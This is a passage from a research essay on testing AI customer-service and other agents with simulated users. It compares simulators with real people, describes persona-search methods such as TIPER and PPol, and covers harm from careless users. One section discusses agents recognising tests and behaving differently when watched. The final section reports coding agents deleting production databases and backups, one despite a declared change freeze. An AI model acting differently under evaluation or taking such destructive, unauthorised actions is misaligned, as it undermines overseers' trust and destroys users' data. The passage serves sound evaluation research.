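By contrast, the agent succeeded less often with the four models trained specially to imitate people than with real customers. One of these models was UserLM, which its developers had found more lifelike than GPT-4o. In tests by Naous and colleagues, its opening messages had as varied a vocabulary as real users' messages, and an AI-text detector was 77–81% confident that messages from UserLM and two similar models were human, compared with 90.2% for real messages. In τ-bench, though, UserLM's messages each had 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers,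 compared with 2.6 for people's, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The Carnegie Mellon researchers attribute the lower success rates to poor instruction-following. A simulator can therefore make an agent fail more often without reproducing human error any more realistically.

A simulator can also predict success well without resembling people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as one group of people compared with the others, but an index of only 60.3. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but also a higher calibration error, 0.172. A tester who only needs this agent's success rate would do better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But even if the success rate is correct, the simulated failures could have the wrong causes, as with the driving simulators that matched crash records.

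The researchers also tried to close the gap by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, this made the model more like real people in some ways and less like them in others.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
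| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing the plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer showed less emotion after being told to show more. This was one small experiment, and the researchers don't conclude from it that prompting can't work, but the experiment shows that correcting one behavior can disturb others.

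### Human errors that the comparison left out

The study probably undercounts carelessness because the researchers kept only the human conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had followed the instructions, which included not making up facts such as a user ID. GPT-5 rejected 15 of the 51 conversations that a researcher also checked by hand, and the researcher considered 6 of those 15 acceptable. Paid participants need some filtering, because a few will type anything to finish, but this filter could also remove someone who tried hard and misread an order number. The 63.6% success rate therefore applies to fairly careful customers.

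The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one agent with people, had only three human conversations per task, and recruited mostly English speakers. They measured reactions to errors by searching every message for certain words, which doesn't show whether the customer was reacting to anything the agent had done. Participants were also playing a part. Someone pretending to want a cheaper flight may check the booking less carefully than someone paying for it, or may follow the written instructions more carefully than people follow their own plans.

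τ-bench's automatic scores also often disagree with people's judgments. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement arises because the scoring program accepts only one final state of the database when another might also satisfy the customer. But customers can't see the database, so some may have been happy with an agent that had changed the wrong order. The survey doesn't distinguish these two cases, although a study of carelessness should look for customers who fail to notice an agent's mistake.

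### Too easy on some tasks and too hard on others

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a second human study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks and an older agent, GPT-4o. They first had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each candidate task, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five. Each participant did four of the tasks.

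In the first test, which covered all 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded in 67.0% of conversations when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. So if two companies test their agents with different simulators, a lead of 9 percentage points might come entirely from the simulated customers.

On the 18 selected tasks, the agent succeeded in 50% of simulated conversations and 45.2% of conversations with Americans. The differences were larger within some groups of tasks, and they went in both directions. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on the tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator. It succeeded with only 39.0% of Americans on the tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

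This fits with the higher success rates in the Carnegie Mellon study, because the size and direction of the overall error depend on the mix of tasks. If 80% of a benchmark's tasks were like the moderately difficult ones and 20% like the hardest, the success rate would be 48% with simulated customers and about 37% with people. If the hardest tasks made up 70% instead, it would be 18% with simulated customers and about 33% with people.

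Chance may explain part of the result for the hardest tasks. Seshadri and colleagues used simulated runs to pick the tasks, and a task with a true success rate of 31% has about a 16% chance of failing five times in a row. Some of the tasks that seemed impossible with simulated customers probably failed all five runs by chance. Chance doesn't explain the results for the moderately difficult tasks as easily. The average success rate over all the shop tasks was 67.8%, so tasks that scored 60% by bad luck would tend to improve in new runs, whereas their success rate fell with people. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

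Simulated users also seem to push results towards the extremes because they vary too little. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients asked three chatbots about ten medical scenarios, ten times for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right kind of care either every time or never. If the true success rate for a combination were 31%, all ten attempts would fail only about 2% of the time, so luck can't account for this pattern. A more varied population would include some people who succeed where the typical simulated user fails, and vice versa.

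### Different errors for different groups

A single simulated customer can't represent everyone equally well. Seshadri and colleagues compared white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Outside the United States, they recruited only 18- to 34-year-olds. The calibration error here is calculated across six levels of difficulty and given in percentage points.

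| Americans aged | Success rate, Standard American English | Success rate, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard American English | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

Overall, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of AAVE speakers. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A developer who saw only the simulated success rate of 50% would estimate the first group's rate fairly accurately, but would underestimate failures with the second group by about 106 per 1,000 conversations. In the other countries, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of conversations with Indians, 43.5% with Kenyans and 43.7% with Nigerians, with calibration errors of 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6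 respectively. The differences in success between countries could easily be due to chance.

The calibration errors are less certain than the success rates. Most groups had about 40 people, so each level of difficulty had fewer than 30 conversations. Random variation would give even a perfect simulator an error of around 5 points. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. The study also can't separate dialect from race, because the researchers selected participants by both.

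The researchers tried two prompts to make the simulated customers more representative, but neither helped every group. The first, an instruction to use polite phrases sparingly, lowered the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indians, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. It also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different level of difficulty, though some would probably have moved in any new set of five runs. The second prompt gave the simulated customer a typical name and a home city. It lowered the error by 7.9 points for India, raised it by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed it for Nigeria.

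### Who caused the failure?

Seshadri and colleagues came closer to measuring carelessness when they read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and decided who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 22 of the simulated conversations and 11 of the human ones. The customer alone was at fault in 18 simulated conversations and 28 human ones, and both were at fault in 1 and 5. (The rest had other causes.)

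About 55% of conversations with American customers failed. If the customers were at least partly at fault in 33 of every 45 failures, they contributed to failure in roughly 40% of their conversations. The same calculation gives roughly 21% for simulated customers. The samples are small and the researchers made the judgements themselves, but a twofold difference would matter to a developer deciding whether to improve the agent's reasoning or its questions to customers.

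The human failures came from ambiguity, misunderstanding and people doing only part of what their instructions asked. The study doesn't divide them into slips, lapses and mistakes. It shows that simulated customers cause too few failures, but not whether testers should make them forget more, misread more or confirm things without reading them.

The medical study shows two errors more clearly. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked what care each scenario called for and which conditions might be responsible. Some people used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers collected 600 answers for each chatbot and 600 from the control group.

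| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People lost information at two points, the first being when they described the problem. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the person never mentioned any more symptoms. Many of these omissions are probably mistakes in Reason's sense, because patients may not mention a stiff neck if they don't know it matters. At least one participant deliberately held back a detail to test the chatbot's suggestions.

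The second loss came after the chatbots answered. They mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of people's final answers included one. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions on average, about a third of which were correct, and people weren't much better than chance at picking the right ones. Patients simulated by GPT-4o named a relevant condition far more often. GPT-4o can diagnose most of the scenarios by itself, and telling it that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge.

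The simulated patients' scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find hard. For choosing care, when the simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. This is partly because the simulated scores jump between 0% and 100%, which exaggerates differences between scenarios. For naming conditions, the simulated and human scores were unrelated. The chatbots date from 2024, so the human scores don't show how well people would do with current ones. A stronger chatbot might ask about missing symptoms, which would reduce the first kind of error but not necessarily the second.

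### How people react to a bad agent

Real customers also lose patience, and a simulated customer who doesn't will give a bad agent too many chances. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,146 conversations between 897 people and a clothes-shopping assistant. It randomly assigned about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad version of the assistant, which misread keywords, went off on tangents and used a degraded search. People reported frustration in 16% of cases with the bad assistant and 6% with the good one.

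The researchers then built three simulated shoppers. The first had only a prompt, with an instruction to leave if it became too annoyed. The second saw three similar human conversations before each message, and the third was a model trained on the human conversations. To see whether the second and third could also imitate how people react to a bad assistant, the researchers gave them only human conversations with the good assistant, then tested them with the bad one. Both became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, as people had. *ConvApparel*, Google's short account of the work, reports that the shopper with only a prompt stayed unnaturally polite and patient (Meshi and Goldman, 2026).

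Even the better simulators were easy to detect. The researchers trained a language model to tell human conversations from simulated ones, and it was right 99% of the time. On average, it gave simulated conversations a 0.4% probability of being human. A simpler program that used only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. These results are consistent with the high scores that Naous and colleagues got from an AI-text detector, because that detector hadn't been trained on their simulators. When Meshi and colleagues trained their detector only on the simplest shopper, it classified about 96% of the trained shopper's conversations as human.

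ConvApparel measures style and reactions. Participants shopped as if for themselves, so there was no correct purchase to check theirs against, and no way to tell if someone had asked for the wrong size. The result is still useful for testing carelessness, because a frustrated customer may leave before the agent finds her mistake. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared people and simulated users under almost identical conditions and also found significant differences in behaviour.

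### Can the agent tell that the customer isn't real?

If a simple word count can identify a simulated customer, an agent might be able to as well, and might then behave more carefully than it would with a real one. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that a test may be a poor guide to real use if models recognise it and change their behaviour. The study distinguishes models that mention a test unprompted from models that can identify one when asked. It also separates clues in the task from clues in the surroundings, such as the files and tools available.

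In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that the model showed signs of thinking it was being tested far more often in traditional safety tests than in real chats. Many of those tests use prompts chosen to be difficult or adversarial, so the difference doesn't show how often an agent would realise that an ordinary customer asking for a refund was simulated.

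Instead of simulating the user, the researchers take a real conversation with an earlier model, keep everything up to and including one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. These conversations looked like tests about as often as real ones did. They also contain real people's slips and omissions, at roughly the rate that product's users make them. The method predicted well which kinds of misbehaviour would be common after release, although its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. For studying carelessness, it has the same limitation as replayed traffic, because the recorded user can't answer if the new model asks whether they really mean July.

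Models don't always treat tests differently from real use, at least in what they write. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that statements by the language model Beam that it was being tested were about as common in safety tests as in real use, except in tests where the user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. Searching for such statements gives weaker evidence than asking the model directly, because it might notice a test without mentioning it.

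None of these three studies isolates whether the simulated user is what reveals to an agent that it is being tested. Meshi and colleagues' detector was right only 57% of the time before any training, barely better than chance, which suggests that simulated users may be hard to recognise. But the detector was a small model, and an agent that has practised on thousands of simulated customers might have learned to recognise them. A direct test would replace the simulated customer's messages with a person's, keep the task, tools and database the same, and measure whether the agent became less likely to identify the interaction as a test or less careful about asking for confirmation.

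### Cost, repeatability and rankings

Simulated users cost far less than real people. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people to work with nine AI assistants on maths problems and written documents, and collected 909 conversations. A maths conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with their best simulated user, while a document conversation cost $6.50 and $0.10.

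Tests with simulated users are also easier to repeat. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the conversation differed 78.5% of the time, and by more than a point on a ten-point scale 41.9% of the time. On the maths problems, only one person in a pair got the right answer in 35.3% of cases. A developer comparing two assistants needs many people to average out such differences, but can have the same simulated users talk to both.

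A simulator used to choose between assistants only has to rank them correctly. Dou and colleagues measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores give the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. With a basic prompt, the correlation between simulated and human results was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulated users had profiles describing how particular people wrote and interacted. The profiles for the document task also described what those people knew and wanted. The 0.77 for maths is close to the most the method could achieve, because the language model that rated the conversations reached only 0.83 when it rated the human ones.

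These correlations somewhat overstate the evidence that the simulators can rank assistants. They compare 27 combinations of an assistant with a difficulty level or document type, so a simulator gets some credit for predicting that hard problems lead to worse conversations. The researchers also took each profile from the human conversation that the simulator then had to match. If someone kept asking an unclear assistant to repeat itself, her profile might list frequent requests for repetition, which would give the simulator information about the assistant. In the document task, people rated all the assistants similarly except two weak ones, so much of the agreement may come from identifying those two.

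Dou and colleagues then used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants, most of which their human participants had never tried. On documents, 17 of the 18 got average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10. Differences that small should be checked with real people before anyone relies on the order. They looked mainly at style and ratings, but they also compared whether simulated and real students reached the right answer. They found that simulators had trouble reproducing people's grammar mistakes.

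Neither human study with τ-bench can show whether agents rank the same with simulated users as with real people, because each gave people only one agent. The Carnegie Mellon researchers repeated part of their work with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their index ranked five simulators in nearly the same order. This shows that the index ranks simulators consistently, but it doesn't test whether simulators rank agents correctly. Agents that differ mainly in reasoning may well rank the same with real people. The order is more likely to change if one agent checks unclear requests and the other guesses, because simulated customers who explain everything at the start give the first agent little chance to benefit from checking.

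The researchers recommend using simulators for a broad comparison of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. For a test of carelessness, the tester should keep the conversations in which people made honest errors and record what they got wrong. Running several simulators helps show that a result doesn't depend on one model or prompt, but it can't replace the check with people, because the simulators may all differ from people in the same ways.

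## How can a test search for difficult users while keeping the task solvable?

A program can search for the simulated customers that an agent serves worst, much as adversarial search looks for the traffic that a car handles worst. But the easiest customers to find are the ones no agent could serve. If a customer refuses to give her travel date, or insists on a refund to a card that isn't hers, the agent will fail however good it is. The search therefore has to keep the task solvable.

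Suppose a tester compares two personas, or written descriptions of how a simulated customer behaves. Persona A always leaves the task solvable, and the agent fails 30% of the time. Persona B makes half the tasks impossible, and the agent fails 10% of the rest, so its measured failure rate is 55%. A search that simply selects the persona with the higher failure rate would keep B, although A exposes three times as many of the agent's own failures per solvable task.

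### How often simulated users break their own tasks

*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a benchmark whose simulated customers are skeptical, confused, impatient or incoherent. In 244 conversations (28.0%), the customer made an error serious enough to affect the task. Most often, customers dropped or contradicted one of their own requirements. Others made up facts or broke the simulation, for example by revealing their instructions. The audit had no ordinary customers for comparison, so it doesn't show how many of the errors came from the added traits. Confused customers had the lowest error rate, at 25.2%, which suggests that the errors weren't mainly caused by the simulator acting confused.

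*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer errors in a set of banking tasks. Two people with customer-service expertise read 194 conversations and found task-critical user errors in only 4. They didn't count minor inconsistencies that left the task solvable. The simulated customers had no difficult traits, and they had written rules for what to do at important moments, such as asking for faster delivery if the agent offers a choice.

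Some benchmarks check every conversation before scoring it. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, test agents that talk to callers by voice. A language model looks for five kinds of caller error, and the system reruns any call that contains one. In tests of four agents, 12.0% of calls needed a rerun. Among 714 calls with behavioural errors, the caller hung up too early in 63.9%, made a choice that her instructions ruled out in 52.9%, and left out necessary information in 28.6%. (Many calls had more than one error.)

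Lee, Chay and colleagues (2025), in *From Conversation to Query Execution*, do the same for agents that search hospital databases, and tell the simulated user what went wrong before the next attempt. They rerun every conversation in which the simulated user made an error, whether or not the agent succeeded. If they reran only failures, the agent would get a second chance when a user error hurt it, but would keep any success that a user error helped it achieve.

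Reruns can also remove realistic carelessness. If an agent's wording makes callers think it has finished and hang up, rerunning those calls could hide that flaw in the agent.

### How TIPER evolves a difficult customer

Xie and colleagues' method, TIPER, builds the integrity check into the search. Write *J*ᵢ(*p*) for the agent's average score on task *i* when the customer has persona *p*, counting only conversations in which the customer kept the task intact. Write *p*₀ for the benchmark's ordinary customer. The aim is to find the persona that lowers the average score the most:

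$$\max_p\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[J_i(p_0)-J_i(p)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(p)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where *ρ(p)* is the share of conversations that stay valid and *ε* is the share of invalid ones that the tester will tolerate. Persona B would fail this condition. Nobody can calculate these quantities directly, so TIPER approximates them by running conversations:

1. **Divide the tasks.** In Telecom, a set of phone-support tasks, 30 tasks serve for inventing personas, 30 for choosing among them and 54 for the final test.
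2. **Rewrite a persona.** A language model reads conversations in which the agent succeeded or failed with the current persona. It proposes three ways to make the customer harder to serve, picks one and rewrites about half the description. The new persona can change how the customer communicates but not what she wants. Conversations that run out of time don't count, so stalling doesn't help.
3. **Check the text.** A smaller model rejects personas that sound unnatural, mention details of a particular task, or tell the customer to invent facts or deny ones she knows. Another filter removes near copies of earlier personas.
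4. **Compare it with its parent.** The persona continues only if the agent scores lower with it on a small batch of tasks, usually ten.
5. **Apply the integrity gate.** The agent attempts each of the 30 selection tasks twice, and language models read the failed conversations. If more than 5% contain a serious customer error, TIPER rejects the persona. A single error is therefore enough to reject a persona that causes fewer than 20 failures.
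6. **Select task by task.** A persona drops out if another makes the agent do at least as badly on every task and worse on at least one. This lets a persona that causes trouble with refunds survive beside one that causes trouble with cancellations, although TIPER keeps at most three.
7. **Test the winner.** After 15 rounds, TIPER takes the persona with the lowest average score on the selection tasks and runs three new conversations on each test task. Two language models read all of these, and a conversation counts only if neither finds a serious customer error.

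One search for difficult users, set in an online shop, produced a simulated customer who thinks about one item at a time. She wanted a different laptop, a new delivery address for the laptop order and a different watch. She mentioned the address late, but the agent had all the details before it changed anything. It then wrongly decided that it couldn't change both the address and the laptop on one order, and made her choose between them. The same agent had made all three changes for the ordinary simulated customer.

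### What the search found

With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the score fell by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points in all 12 settings that Xie and colleagues tried. The table shows six of them.

| Setting | Ordinary customer | TIPER customer | Fall in points | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 89.9% | 56.2% | 33.7 | 21.1 to 46.1 |
| Telecom | 81.5% | 56.2% | 25.3 | 12.3 to 38.9 |
| Delivery | 66.7% | 41.7% | 25.0 | 15.0 to 35.0 |
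| Airline | 86.7% | 76.7% | 10.0 | −7.2 to 27.8 |
| Retail | 78.4% | 71.6% | 6.8 | −5.6 to 19.8 |
| Banking | 33.3% | 27.5% | 5.8 | −8.2 to 19.9 |

The drops in score for Airline, Retail and Banking could each be due to chance, but if personas made no difference, all 12 scores would drop only about once in 4,000 attempts. Xie and colleagues also repeated the search with each of seven agents in four of the settings. The score dropped in all 28 combinations, by a median of 22.9 points, though the intervals for 8 of them include zero.

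The same two language models screened the personas during the search and checked the final conversations, so the search might have favored personas with flaws that these models tend to miss. A human audit makes this unlikely to explain the results. Reviewers read 150 failures that the models had accepted, without knowing which method had produced them. They judged the task valid in 148 and identified a specific mistake by the agent in 143 of those.

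Protecting the task also made the search more effective. Removing the integrity gate reduced the fall on Telecom from 25.3 points to 10.5, and removing the text check reduced it to 4.3. Xie and colleagues suggest that the checks steer the search away from tricks that break a task or work on only one task. Such tricks seem effective during the search but don't help in the final test, which discards invalid conversations and uses new tasks.

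The customers that TIPER found mostly gave too little information, raised requests one at a time or insisted on taking one small step at a time. Some did not correct the agent's wrong assumption. This is a common kind of carelessness, and it often occurred when the agent accepted the customer's account without checking it. The model writes the personas to make the agent fail, but the customers it describes are not trying to do that.

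TIPER's customers also resembled people slightly more than the ordinary ones did, although the search didn't aim for this. On the User-Sim Index, they scored 73.1 for Airline and 74.3 for Retail, compared with 67.5 and 72.0 for the ordinary customers and over 90 for people. But the simulated users that Shim and colleagues designed by hand to send incomplete messages scored 79.6 for Retail. These scores don't cover customers' mistakes.

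### The same persona played by another model

All these results came from GPT-5.4 playing the customer. When DeepSeek V4 Flash played the same Telecom persona, the agent's score fell by 4.3 points instead of 25.3, and with Claude Sonnet 5 it fell by 4.9. On Delivery, the fall shrank from 25.0 points to 12.5 and 5.8. (Each fall is relative to an ordinary customer played by the same model.)

GPT-5.4 played both the agent and the customer here, but the other six agents also did worse on Telecom when GPT-5.4 was the customer, by 13.0 to 39.5 points. The models playing the customer may have acted out the persona differently. Xie and colleagues didn't measure how faithfully each one followed it, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 exaggerated the behaviour or the others toned it down.

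The persona's text therefore doesn't fully specify a difficult customer. A developer can still fix the mistakes found in the conversations, since the reviewers confirmed they were real. But a claim that an agent scores 25 points lower with a certain type of customer needs evidence from several simulators, and preferably from people who behave that way.

### Searching for realistic customers

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, also evolve personas, but select them for resembling real users and ignore whether the agent fails. Their method, PPol, evolves a short program that writes a group of up to ten personas for any task. One might be a distracted commuter and another a forgetful elderly person. A language model repeatedly edits the program, which earns the score

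$$M=\lambda_h H+\lambda_b B,\qquad \lambda_h+\lambda_b=1$$

*H* is human-likeness, the average probability that a classifier gives to the user being human. The classifier looks at 19 features of the user's messages, such as their length and how often she pushes back. *B* is coverage, which treats each conversation as a point with those 19 features as coordinates:

$$B=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d_1+d_2}{2d_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

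Here *d*₁ is the average distance from a real conversation to the nearest simulated one, *d*₂ is the average distance from a simulated conversation to the nearest real one, and *d*_ref is the average distance between two real conversations. A large *d*₁ means that the personas miss some kinds of people, and a large *d*₂ means that some personas don't resemble any real person.

On shop tasks, PPol raised human-likeness from 0.11 with the ordinary simulator to 0.78, compared with 0.95 for people, and raised coverage from 0.05 to 0.60. In a blind test, people judged PPol's customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for ordinary simulated ones. The blind test matters because the classifier was trained only to tell people from the ordinary simulator, so personas might score well on it without being lifelike.

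High coverage doesn't require realistic proportions. If 90% of real customers are brief and 10% are chatty, a group with one persona of each kind has the same coverage as a group with nine brief personas and one chatty one. PPol's customers did match the frequencies of the 19 features better than ordinary ones, with an average overlap of 79% compared with 56%. But these features describe how people write, and none of them shows whether a customer gave the wrong date.

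Chopra and colleagues also trained one agent on conversations with ordinary simulated customers and another on a mixture that included PPol's. In 239 chats with real people, the agent trained on the mixture succeeded in 36.4% and the other in 29.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent trained on the mixture took unwanted actions in 10.2% of its chats, compared with 18.6% for the other, which is somewhat stronger evidence that the mixture helped.

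PPol's instructions tell each customer to keep the task's goal, but the method seems to have no gate like TIPER's for finished conversations. When Xie and colleagues compared the two methods, TIPER caused larger falls. However, they changed PPol's aim to making the agent fail for that comparison, so the result doesn't show how well the original PPol achieves its own aim.

### Changing one message at a time

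A tester can also keep the simulated customer the same and change only her messages. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a language model to make messages ambiguous, contradictory, off topic or cluttered with irrelevant detail, or to make them probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. These five categories come from records of real conversations. The researchers adjusted the language model's instructions to lower the performance of one reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. They then used the same final instructions for every agent.

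Every agent is therefore tested with the same method of altering messages, which makes comparisons fairer than with TIPER, where each agent faces its own persona. But the altered messages may miss weaknesses that the reference agent doesn't share. They also can't easily reproduce a habit that lasts through a whole conversation, such as answering only the first of several questions.

On τ²-bench, altered user messages lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 81% to 72% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73% to 65%. o3's fell only from 70% to 68%. If o3 was the reference agent, the adjustment did little to expose its weak points. The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 20.8%, also includes the effect of faulty tool responses, which lowered success rates more than the altered user messages did.

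Wang and colleagues call contradictory instructions the most damaging kind of user message, but in their shop tasks, ambiguous messages harmed every model listed more than contradictory ones did. AgentNoiseBench deliberately includes contradictions, while TIPER discards many conversations that contain them. The two methods evidently use different criteria for a valid task.

### Scoring an agent when the user is wrong

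TIPER's judges accept a customer who is vague, forgets to mention something, is mistaken about what is broken, or makes a wrong assumption but accepts a correction. They reject one who invents account details or contradicts her own goal, such as by saying she wants to exchange only a lamp when her instructions list two items. They also reject a customer who repeats a wrong value when questioned, or whose wrong value leads the agent to the wrong item. These rules make it easier to attribute a failure to the agent, but like the ARGUS checklist, they exclude errors that real people make.

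The rules can also hide the difference between a careful agent and a careless one. Suppose 100 customers want to cancel a June booking but type "July", and 80 of them would notice the error if the agent read the booking back. A careless agent cancels the July booking without checking. The judges discard all 100 conversations because the wrong month led the agent to the wrong booking, so it has no recorded failures. A careful agent reads the booking back and succeeds in 80 conversations. The judges discard the other 20, so it has no recorded failures either.

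TIPER's judges allow a false statement if the customer's instructions tell her to make it, so they would allow a scripted mistake. But the test must also define the right response to the mistake, which depends on what the agent can find out. The task is then valid if a right response exists, even if the customer doesn't get what she asked for.

| Situation | Example | What the agent should do | What to score |
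|---|---|---|---|
| The records contradict the user | She says the bank has approved her disputes, but they are still under review | Check | No money credited |
| The records can't settle it | She has bookings in June and July and types "July" by mistake | Ask | The agent names the booking and waits for a yes before cancelling |
| The request is allowed but rests on a false belief | She thinks rebooking is free | Warn | The agent states the fee before rebooking |
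| The rules forbid the request | She wants compensation she isn't entitled to | Decline | Records unchanged |

In the disputes example, which comes from Shi and colleagues, many agents believed the customer and applied the credits even though the system had just shown them that a dispute was under review. Such misplaced trust accounted for about 4% of the failures in their tests. Comparing the final state of the database with the correct one is enough to catch this error, because the records show whether the customer is right.

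When the agent should ask or warn, the tester shouldn't score it on the final state alone. If the customer confirms the July booking after the agent has read it back, the agent has no way of knowing that she is wrong, and the tester should give it credit for asking. Bogavelli and colleagues have a suitable measure, in which a language model lowers an agent's rating if the agent acts on ambiguous or contradictory input without clarifying it. The model also lowers the rating if the agent skips a required confirmation, even if the final state is correct.

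An agent that questioned everything would do very well on tests in which the customer is always wrong, so the tester also needs matching tasks in which the customer is right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 customers type the wrong month, and 16 of them notice when the agent asks. An agent that always asks prevents 16 wrong cancellations but asks 980 unnecessary questions. Those questions are probably worthwhile for a cancellation that can't be undone, but not for a seat preference the customer can change later. The tester can make this judgement by counting unnecessary questions and refusals.

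### A difficult customer without a frequency

TIPER's Telecom result doesn't say how often GPT-5.4 would fail with real customers. If a share *q* of customers behaved like the persona and the rest like the ordinary simulated customer, the agent's success rate would be

$$S=(1-q)\times 81.5\%+q\times 56.2\%$$

The success rate would be 81.2% with *q* at 1%, close to the ordinary result, and 73.9% with *q* at 30%. Nobody has given a value of *q* for any of these personas. Importance sampling could correct for testing a rare persona too often, but only if the tester knew how common it was in real use. That is also unknown for PPol's personas, even though they look more like real people.

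The drops in score also can't be used to rank the agents. On Telecom, MiniMax-M3 lost 37.0 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 13.0, but each faced a persona from its own search, and one search may have been more successful than the other. On Delivery, GPT-5.4 lost 25.0 points when GPT-5.5 wrote the personas and only 7.5 when GLM-5.2 did. A small drop can therefore mean that the agent handles difficult users well or that the search missed its weakness. Repeating the searches would help distinguish the two. This should be affordable, since Xie and colleagues estimate that the main experiments in all 12 settings cost $1,500 to $2,500 in model fees.

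A whole persona is also hard to count in real conversations, because it combines many habits and no customer will match it exactly. It would be easier to identify the behaviour that caused the failures, such as answering only the first of two questions, and count how often real customers do that. The tester would then need to run the agent with simulated customers who have only that habit, because the fall in performance was measured with the whole persona.

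## What harm can follow when an ordinary user is careless with an agent?

On 26 February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a small website to Amazon's cloud. Within about an hour the agent had deleted the database of a different site, a course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. A benchmark that scores only task success would count this as one failure, the same as booking the wrong seat on a flight. To judge how much carelessness matters, a tester also has to know what a failure destroys and whether anyone had a chance to stop it.

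### Three deleted databases

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) explains that he was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and uses a "state file" to record what exists. He had changed computers and forgotten to bring the state file, so Terraform treated the cloud as empty and started building duplicates. He noticed, stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive that contained the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, replaced the current state file with the old one and ran a command that deletes everything the file lists, which deleted the database and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

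In Reason's terms, forgetting the state file was a lapse, and letting the final command run was a mistake, because Grigorev believed it covered only the duplicates. He had also rejected the agent's advice to keep the two sites separate, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent contributed by swapping the state files without making sure he knew, and by choosing a much broader command than the job needed. The small setup error on a new laptop, to which Fortune (2026) traced the loss, had by itself produced only some unwanted duplicates.

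In two other cases the user's error is harder to find. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, erasing data on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, so his only error, if any, was letting the agent reach live data. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single request to its cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems before making the connections safe. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task and reports a 30-hour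 outage.

A careful user can suffer the same loss as a careless one, but the careless user gives the agent more opportunities to cause it and may miss the last chance to prevent it.

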